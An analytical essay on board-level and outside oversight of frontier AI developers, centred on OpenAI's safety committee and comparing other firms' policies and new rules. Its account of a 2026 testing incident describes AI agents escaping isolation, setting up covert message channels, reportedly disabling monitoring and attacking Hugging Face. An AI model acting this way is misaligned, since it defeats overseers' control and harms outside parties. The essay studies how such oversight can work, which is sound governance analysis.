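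Financial considerations can still influence the committee's decisions indirectly. A director could sincerely argue that OpenAI must earn enough to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that a prompt release therefore serves humanity. The Foundation also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, by Not For Private Gain's estimate. If a delay cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told the court OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity", but as the value of the charity's stake grows, so does the amount it may appear to lose when the committee is cautious.

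The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists almost the same powers. It also explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everybody. At least one public official can therefore complain on behalf of people who own no shares. California's attorney general must get advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, so OpenAI should not be able to weaken it quietly.

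### Last in a line of reviewers

A model reaches the SSC only after researchers, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel of company leaders that recommends safeguards) and senior managers have dealt with it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says only that decisions at the internal stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

Because the committee reviews a release last, specialists have already done most of the technical work, but warnings can be lost at several earlier stages. Suppose the researchers, the advisory group and senior managers each pass on 80% of the serious warnings they find or receive. Only 51% would reach the committee, even though nobody had hidden very much. If committee members also talked to the researchers directly and uncovered half of the lost warnings, the share would rise to 76%.

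In 2024, OpenAI planned for company leaders to brief the SSC on safety tests for major releases, and for members to meet regularly with people from the safety and security teams. Kolter said at the trial that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, according to live coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026). That was about fifty for each of the four directors named in 2024, so the committee probably hears mainly from senior staff or from whoever management sends.

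### Two formal delays

Kolter's May 2026 testimony is the best evidence that the SSC has real authority. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions and requests for data before the final review had held up models many more times. He also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

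Delays and requests for information are better signs of influence than votes, and Kolter described both. The committee's rate of formal delays also looks respectable compared with how often the Israeli boards wholly or partly rejected their chief executives' proposals, which was about 2.4% of the time. Even if the committee had reviewed forty models by then, which is only a guess, two formal delays would be 5% of them. However, many of the Israeli proposals were more routine than releasing an AI model.

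Kolter was describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was defending its conduct, but the number is probably right because he was under oath and company records could have contradicted a false count. It is harder to judge how significant the delays were without knowing which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what changed in the meantime. A three-day wait for a missing table would count the same as a three-month wait for engineers to repair a dangerous flaw.

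The lack of pushback has two plausible explanations. Managers may accept that the SSC has the final word, as sponsors of clinical trials usually accept advice to stop. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to the company. A request that made OpenAI miss an important launch while a competitor went ahead would better test whether managers accept the committee's authority.

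### An accident during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that use a model and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. According to a complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days.

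Not For Private Gain pieced together the preceding weeks from OpenAI's own reports, press articles and a conference talk:

- From 12 May, agents working on separate tasks exchanged messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems. A team noticed them that month but did not grasp what it meant.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
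- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents soon found another way to communicate.
- The attack began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had monitors that could check the models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but it acknowledged that they did not run on these tests.

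The incident exposed a gap between approving releases and overseeing tests. The SSC formally oversees both the development and the deployment of models, but the briefings OpenAI described in 2024 concentrated on major releases and on monitoring afterwards. One of the two models involved in the July incident was not available to the public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If directors first look closely at a model when managers want to release it, they are too late to prevent harm during testing.

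Part-time work makes this gap hard to close. A committee that met once a month, on a date unrelated to events in the laboratory, would have had about a 47% chance of meeting in the two weeks between the staff's decision on 27 June and the attack, and a 13% chance of meeting in the four days after the tests resumed. A meeting would have helped only if somebody had put the matter on the agenda. Staff might not have done so, because they had just judged that it did not require them to stop. NASA's safety panel was in a similar position during Columbia's last flight.

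OpenAI could require staff to tell the committee about every escape from a test environment, as a food company might require managers to report every positive listeria test. But according to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. If all of these happened within a year, there were about three every two weeks. Part-time directors could not investigate every incident, but a small staff could sort the reports and call a meeting when one looked serious.

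The warnings are also easier to recognise in hindsight. A message board full of chatting agents may have looked more like a curiosity than the start of an attack. Anthropic and Meta have also had incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, because the agents had already brought down a server by then.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

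OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the attack. It has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions look cautious in some respects, but it is easy to give the SSC credit, or blame, that may belong to managers:

| Event in 2026 | What is known about the SSC | What is not established |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July | OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation | Whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or asked it about resuming the tests |
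| GPT-6 Astra, released in September | It had the authority to halt the release | Whether it asked for any of the delays, safeguards or limits on access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld in September | It had the authority to keep the model unreleased | Whether it asked for this, or managers had already decided |

OpenAI's head of safety systems, a manager, gave the public explanation for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Managers may have withheld it because they expected the committee to refuse its release, in which case the committee had real influence of the kind found in British takeovers. They may equally have feared another attack, a lawsuit or bad publicity. The same doubt applies to September's pause in training and testing the most capable models, which OpenAI says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal.

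OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, did not specify safeguards for a model at the "critical" level, the highest. OpenAI was supposed to add them before any model reached that level. On 1 September it rated Astra's hacking abilities critical, but according to Not For Private Gain it had not updated the framework since April 2025.

OpenAI had announced new protections for Astra in August and promised to revise the framework, so it was not ignoring the danger. But a part-time reviewer is at a disadvantage when it receives the standard and the product together, although protections designed for a particular model may be better than rules written before anyone had seen it. Committees that monitor clinical trials agree on their stopping rules before results come in, while the SSC had to judge Astra's safeguards when managers were still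 deciding what they should be. The SSC may share responsibility for this, since OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve the company's criteria for launching models.

OpenAI has also published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that this policy mostly covers models released outside the company, while the older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI had not approved the agents that attacked Hugging Face for release. If managers came to take only the narrower policy seriously, the SSC would probably hear even less about testing.

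### Members, staff and a second board

Not For Private Gain mainly criticizes the SSC's resources and independence. Its members work part time. The coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give out grants. The Foundation had no chief executive, and Kolter confirmed at the trial that it had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier.

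There is no public evidence that anyone helps the committee, but company employees may do so without any announcement. If they do, they have a conflict of interest, because they are helping to check the work of their own managers.

Under the memorandum, if the Foundation and the company disagree about what support the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. A lack of staff would therefore be the directors' failure as well as the company's. However, they may be reluctant to insist on more support because most of them are also directors of the company.

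In early September, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The other three SSC members named in 2024 held both seats. An SSC member with both seats might support an ambitious launch schedule on the company's board and then have to judge whether the same model needs another month of tests. Directors with both seats must take yearly training on their separate duties, and the company's own compliance chief helps provide it.

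Overlapping boards have a benefit, since directors who follow the business closely may notice when a safety briefing leaves something out. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings without being one of its directors, which is a good way to learn about the business without the conflict of interest. This right would be more useful if every committee member had it.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, adds that he owned shares in Cerebras, a supplier with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. These ties give him a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, and the memorandum requires him to disregard that interest whenever the SSC meets. They do not show that he has ever judged a model leniently.

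Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, testified that the company does AI research and "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out the Foundation's duty to supervise. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and the company does do the research, but this is still an odd description of the Foundation from the chair of the board to which the safety committee belongs.

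Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 9 September. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit research centre and worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

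His appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, met the requirement for another director who sits only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum and suspects a public relations move. The motive matters less than what he can do in the role. He knows the subject about as well as anyone, so a vague briefing should be less likely to satisfy him. But he arrived six days after Astra's release, keeps a senior advisory post in government, and once worked for the company he now reviews. In his government job he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the government loses some of the expertise the committee gains.

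### A letter from three dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They then published a letter to the board, the SSC and two advisory groups, urging OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor, go ahead with plans for outside safety assessors, and protect open discussion between its researchers and people elsewhere.

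OpenAI had accused the fired safety researchers of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their reply that they had followed the company's normal practice at the time and had dealt with outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to speak.

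OpenAI denied any link between the dismissals and safety concerns. Its research leaders said in the statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They agreed with the researchers that models should stay easy to monitor, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the groups that would start the outside assessments.

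Outsiders cannot tell which side is right about the dismissals, because OpenAI has kept the details of its investigation private. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential data, even if that person has raised valid safety concerns. The effect on the SSC depends less on OpenAI's reasons than on what the remaining staff believe. If engineers think they could be fired for talking to a director or an outside expert, the committee will have to rely more on what management tells it.

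The researchers wrote the letter after they had lost their jobs, so it does not show that the SSC had ignored an earlier warning from them. It does give the committee a clear reason to investigate whether safety staff still feel able to report problems. Members could interview those staff without managers present, and the 2024 plan for regular contact with the safety teams is a good reason to do so.

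### Who holds the committee to account

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the restructuring, he said that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced in May that a coalition of more than 50 organisations had asked him to revisit the agreement because of evidence from Musk's trial.

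On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts the more than 80 incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators with the 27 it had disclosed publicly. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cites a company report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring.

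OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had made an extensive, transparent effort to deal with it. No court has ruled on the suit's allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company itself reported the 80 incidents, and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks.

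The suit matters for the SSC because the OpenAI Foundation is a defendant along with the company. The penalty sought in the complaint is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of them, the total would be only $400,000, but other ways of counting violations could produce a far larger sum. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more, since it could give the committee a clear standard to enforce. No SSC member is a named defendant, so the members' personal risk still looks small.

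Public reporting could also hold the committee to account. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked the company to explain when the SSC had used its powers, what staff and money the committee had, and what managers had told it about the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. The answers would fill most of the gaps in the committee's record. But the memorandum makes the company responsible for writing the report, so managers would be describing the committee that is supposed to supervise them.

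The memorandum's arrangement for private meetings has a similar weakness. Senior company staff are available to meet the California attorney general's office every three months, and members of another Foundation committee, on mission and strategy, are available twice a year. The memorandum does not provide for such meetings with the SSC. Under the standing schedule, an official who wanted to know whether managers had withheld a test result would have to ask the managers themselves.

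OpenAI's rules were still changing at the end of 2026. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company was creating a framework to identify when agents act against its instructions or goals. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that AI developers share a set of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. It suggested that the test for the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models. As Free Press Journal describes it, the proposal would limit progress in building AI as well as its release. If OpenAI adopted such limits and had the SSC enforce them, the committee would have a reason to examine a model long before anyone asked to release it.

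## Other AI developers, new rules and proposed designs

No one at the other leading AI developers has given testimony like that of OpenAI's committee chair. Outsiders know about oversight at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly from the safety policies these companies publish. These policies show what the companies have promised, but the companies may do more or less than that.

### How twelve safety policies score

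SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, published the scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025. It based its 65 criteria on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A company got 0% on a criterion if its policy did not mention the subject, and 100% if the policy met the highest standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency between companies.

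| Developer | Rules for deciding on a release | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% or less | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% or less | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | at least 50% | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |

Most of these companies explain how they decide on a release, but few name anyone outside management who could stop one. OpenAI scored well for its committee because its policy lets the board reverse a decision. The same policy makes the company's leaders responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", so their decision stands unless the board reverses it.

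A company that copied the best promise any of the twelve companies had made on each point would score 75% for governance, while the median company scored 20%. This gap was wider than those for the study's other three subjects, which were finding, analysing and reducing risks. SaferAI suggests that AI developers could adopt the risk committees and internal audit that banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago. However, some of the best promises came from companies with less advanced models, and a company can easily make promises about extreme dangers it does not expect to face.

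The scores measure whether a company has made a promise, so a committee that never reads its papers could score as highly as one that delays releases. Companies also break promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the safety document it had committed to publish. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came second for governance with 38%, and SaferAI had helped it write its policy. SaferAI disclosed this help and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it was generous to G42.

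### Anthropic's board and its outside trustees

The study scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, two full-time managers decide: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy.

Specialists at Anthropic write a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report, and the two managers then decide whether to approve it and any release plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they must promptly send it, their decision and the colleagues' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect directors. Ordinarily, neither the board nor the Trust has a right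 under this policy to stop the release.

There is one exception. Anthropic may think the overall danger from advanced AI is high but argue that its own model adds little to it because rivals already offer something similar. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. A veto is sensible here, since almost any developer could excuse almost any release by pointing to its competitors.

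Managers have some control over whether the veto applies, because they approve the report and could base their argument on other grounds. Kraft similarly avoided a shareholder vote on buying Cadbury by changing how it paid. Evasion would be easier to notice at Anthropic, which shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees as well as the board and the Trust, but these readers might notice it only after the release.

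Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The company said it did so because if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The old commitment was also somewhat flexible, since the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put certain required safeguards in place at once.

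A less obvious change may matter as much for part-time reviewers. Under the 2025 version, according to SaferAI's study, the Trust received a deployment decision and the supporting report before Anthropic went ahead. It could object but not veto the release. The current procedure does not guarantee that advance notice. Risk Reports come out every three to six months instead of with each new model, although Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already covered. It must also brief the Trust regularly on its plans, so the trustees may still hear about a release in advance.

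In April, after the rewrite, the Trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they can publish anything except confidential information. This gives the part-time trustees a source of information besides management, which few company boards have.

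The reviewers' comments may come too late to affect a release, though. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The comments could arrive as late as 37 days after the board got the report, and the managers will normally have approved it by then. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

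Unless the Trust requests it, outside review is compulsory only when a report on a "highly capable" model is heavily redacted. A model can qualify as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this a very high bar. The amount of outside review will depend largely on how often the trustees ask for it.

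Directors can also learn of problems without relying entirely on the two managers who decide. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on those reports. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. Blue Bell had no comparable rule requiring that its ten listeria reports reach the board. But a release can happen between quarterly updates, and reports of policy breaches may miss dangers the policy failed to foresee.

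### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers' policies, in the versions that SaferAI scored, say much less about who could stop a release.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework became vaguer about who reviews decisions. One version named three internal councils that might do so, and the next replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer tell which of them to ask about it. Google DeepMind is also part of Alphabet, whose directors oversee search, advertising and many other businesses. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board with that much to supervise will seldom know enough to overrule the managers of one unit.

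Meta made a clear commitment to stop developing a model if its safeguards failed. The commitment applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not bind Meta if a rival had an equally dangerous model. The policy mentions a leadership team that makes decisions, but no board committee. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, so a director who opposed him could lose their seat. Independent directors on a committee at Meta would be much like those Warther modelled, who keep quiet when they expect to lose a vote.

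xAI scored 0% for reporting risks to senior management and the board. Between February and August 2025 it dropped a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards in tests, and changed "would" to "may" in several other places. It scored much better, 75%, for protecting staff who report problems, including to government agencies. An employee at xAI who saw a serious danger would thus have had more support in going to the authorities than in reaching a director.

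### What the new rules ask of boards

In late September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results. Under the clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee receives the reports and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

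Laws in California and the European Union also affect what directors see, but neither gives them a veto:

| Rule | What it asks of a board | Who gains power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An independent committee receives audit reports and makes sure that managers fix problems | Nobody explicitly |
| California's SB 53 | Directors receive anonymous staff reports of danger at least once a quarter | Nobody directly, but the state can fine a developer for breaking its own published policy |
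| EU Code of Practice | A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages severe risks | The European Commission, which can ask for a model's restriction or withdrawal under the AI Act |

A director could argue that a committee with a duty to see problems fixed must hold a release until managers have fixed them. Managers could reply that they will fix the problem after the release, and the clause can also be read that way. An article in the National Law Review notes that the Accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. The Accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

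The Accord might still have some legal effect. If a committee ignored written audit findings, shareholders of a Delaware company could use those findings as evidence of bad faith, as Clovis shareholders did with the slides.

The Accord also leaves the word "independent" open to interpretation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may assess a company or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both comply with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from strict requirements, but she is right about the omission. Under the Accord, a developer can hire and pay its own auditor and keep the report private.

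SB 53, by contrast, is binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety policy that also covers models they use internally, and a developer that breaks its own policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If a month's delay would cost a company $1 billion, a $1 million fine equals the cost of about 43 minutes of delay, so it is unlikely to change a release decision unless the company also fears the publicity. The rule may even discourage strong promises, because a company that writes "may" instead of "will" is harder to catch in a violation. New York's RAISE Act similarly relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

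Developers can sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code presumes that a company has arranged oversight properly if it gives the job to a board committee or a similar independent body. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but the company decides whether they are, and the committee oversees the process. Meta declined to sign in 2025. It still has to obey the Act, but it can show compliance in another way, which need not include a committee.

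### Ethics boards and internal auditors

One proposed remedy is to add a body of specialists alongside the board of directors. *How to design an AI ethics board* lists six jobs for such a body: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping to assess risks, checking how the company manages risk, interpreting the company's ethical principles, and hearing from whistleblowers. The body could be a separate legal entity with a contract that defines its rights. The company could include a veto in that contract, which would give the body more power than Axon's ethics board had.

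Companies have had mixed results. Google shut down an outside AI council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. These cases differ in financial stakes as well as design, since releasing a tool for biologists cost DeepMind little, while refusing to sell a leading product could cost a company billions.

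An ethics board could make a company less safe if other teams came to rely on it. Suppose a company's own safety staff catch 90% of serious flaws and an ethics board catches 30% of those they miss, for a total of 93%. If the staff then relax because somebody else is checking, and catch only 85%, the total falls to 89.5%, slightly below the 90% the staff caught without the board. The paper suggests making clear to staff how much checking the ethics board does.

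The paper also doubts that a part-time board could properly review how a company manages risk, because the work takes so much time and needs unusual expertise. It suggests that outside directors get help from internal audit, a team of full-time employees who check whether a company's controls work as managers claim. Auditors can do this between board meetings. They could compare what a company says it monitors with what it actually monitors, and so find missing monitors, such as those OpenAI did not run on its hacking tests in July 2026.

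When SaferAI scored twelve developers, few had promised anything of the kind, and seven got 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, but it was unclear whether its auditors would examine the risks of its AI models or only check that staff had followed procedure.

Auditors also have to be able to tell the directors things the chief executive would prefer they not hear. If the chief executive sets the head auditor's pay and can dismiss her, she has the same reason to soften a finding as any other employee. For this reason, public companies often have the head of internal audit report to the board's audit committee. An AI developer could have its head auditor report to its safety committee, and let that committee decide her pay and dismissal.

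### Staff who work for the committee

Giving a committee its own employees would address the shortage of time more directly. Five directors who each spend ten days a year on reviews provide a total of 50 days. Two full-time analysts would add about 440. The analysts could read the full test results and talk to engineers, so the directors could spend their time on the difficult cases.

No study in this field compares safety committees that have staff with ones that don't. The closest evidence comes from senior risk officers at banks and the full-time bodies that the Columbia investigators admired, but it isn't clear in either case that full-time work made the difference.

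Some real authority would then move to the staff. Directors who depended on two analysts might follow their advice as routinely as other boards follow management's, and would miss whatever the analysts missed. This is probably an improvement if the analysts work for the committee and have no stake in the launch, but less clearly so if they are on loan from the company and therefore have a conflict of interest. The directors could avoid that conflict by hiring from outside, and they would miss less if they still met some engineers themselves.

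### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

An outside assessor who works within the company can have an insider's access and still be independent of its managers. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 with four organisations are the most detailed example so far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his Substack, thezvi, collected the agreements' terms and the objections to them.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will test claims about the models, for example that training gave them no incentive to subvert safeguards and that they have not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can search for failures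 that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will help monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms on publication are better than the industry's written promises. None of the twelve policies that SaferAI scored contained a commitment to let outside evaluators publish without interference. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

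Critics mostly object to the limits on access. In September Sam Altman had matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. According to Mowshowitz, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can talk only to certain people, and will not check whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour and had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called METR's assignment extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step.

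The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed went further, arguing that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given Altman's public promise.

OpenAI says it designed the rules with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. Security is a real concern because somebody with an employee's access could leak a model or reveal how to defeat its safeguards, so a company should probably extend such access in stages. Security is a weaker reason for leaving past incidents out of METR's assignment, because METR could study records of an attack that was already public without unrestricted access to the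 company.

A narrow assignment, like an incomplete briefing, limits what even skilled assessors can find. A short assignment also lets a company choose the period for which it gets a clean report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027. Transluce would then also learn how test results inform release decisions, which is the part of the agreed or planned work closest to what a release committee needs to know.

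The terms Mowshowitz describes give assessors no vote on a release, so their influence depends on who reads their reports and when. They would help OpenAI's safety committee most by reporting to it directly before a launch, much as an independent statistician reports to the committee monitoring a clinical trial. Under the Accord, an independent committee of the board should receive outside evaluators' reports, but the clause sets no date and does not require managers to wait for the reports.

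Assessors also need to stay independent of the company once they are inside it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is fairly good evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Goodfire would still be a poor choice to judge monitoring tools it had helped build, which is the conflict of interest Desai warns about.

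### Leaving the decision to executives or a regulator

All these designs try to improve part-time oversight. A company could instead leave the decision to full-time executives, as Anthropic's policy mostly does. Executives know the product best and can act on the day something goes wrong, whereas directors may not meet for weeks. They can also weigh a delay against its wider effects, such as a rival with weaker safeguards taking the market. Responsibility for a dangerous release is also easier to assign when two named managers approved it than when nine directors failed to question it.

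However, the executives who know most also want the release most, and working full time does not change that. Boeing's managers knew about the faults in MCAS and kept selling the aircraft. A senior officer whose job is to find problems can help, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides jointly with the chief executive, and the approval procedure has no rule for a disagreement between them. SaferAI could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. An officer who approves a release has some reason to defend it later, so someone else should probably challenge the decision.

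A regulator would also work full time and would earn nothing from the launch. It could bind every developer at once, while even a good committee can only refuse its own company's product. If four companies each had an equally dangerous model, and each had a committee with an independent 80% chance of stopping it, there would still be a 59% chance that at least one of the models would be released.

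Anthropic accepts much of this. In its policy, it describes governance by third parties as likely the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Those parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. The company may be sincere, but it gives up little by recommending a regulator that does not exist, and in the meantime its own managers make these decisions.

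A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a federal review of certain advanced models before release, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that taking part is voluntary. A law would be harder to undo than an order, and Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI on his first day back in office, 17 months earlier. A change of leadership at the FDA affected its advisory committees in a similar way.

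Regulators would also depend on developers for much of their information. The National Law Review points out that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, and suggests that government might instead set standards for controls and independent audits. Developers would still need competent people inside the company to receive the audits and act on them. They would need such people even if a regulator could forbid releases, because that power would not cover accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.
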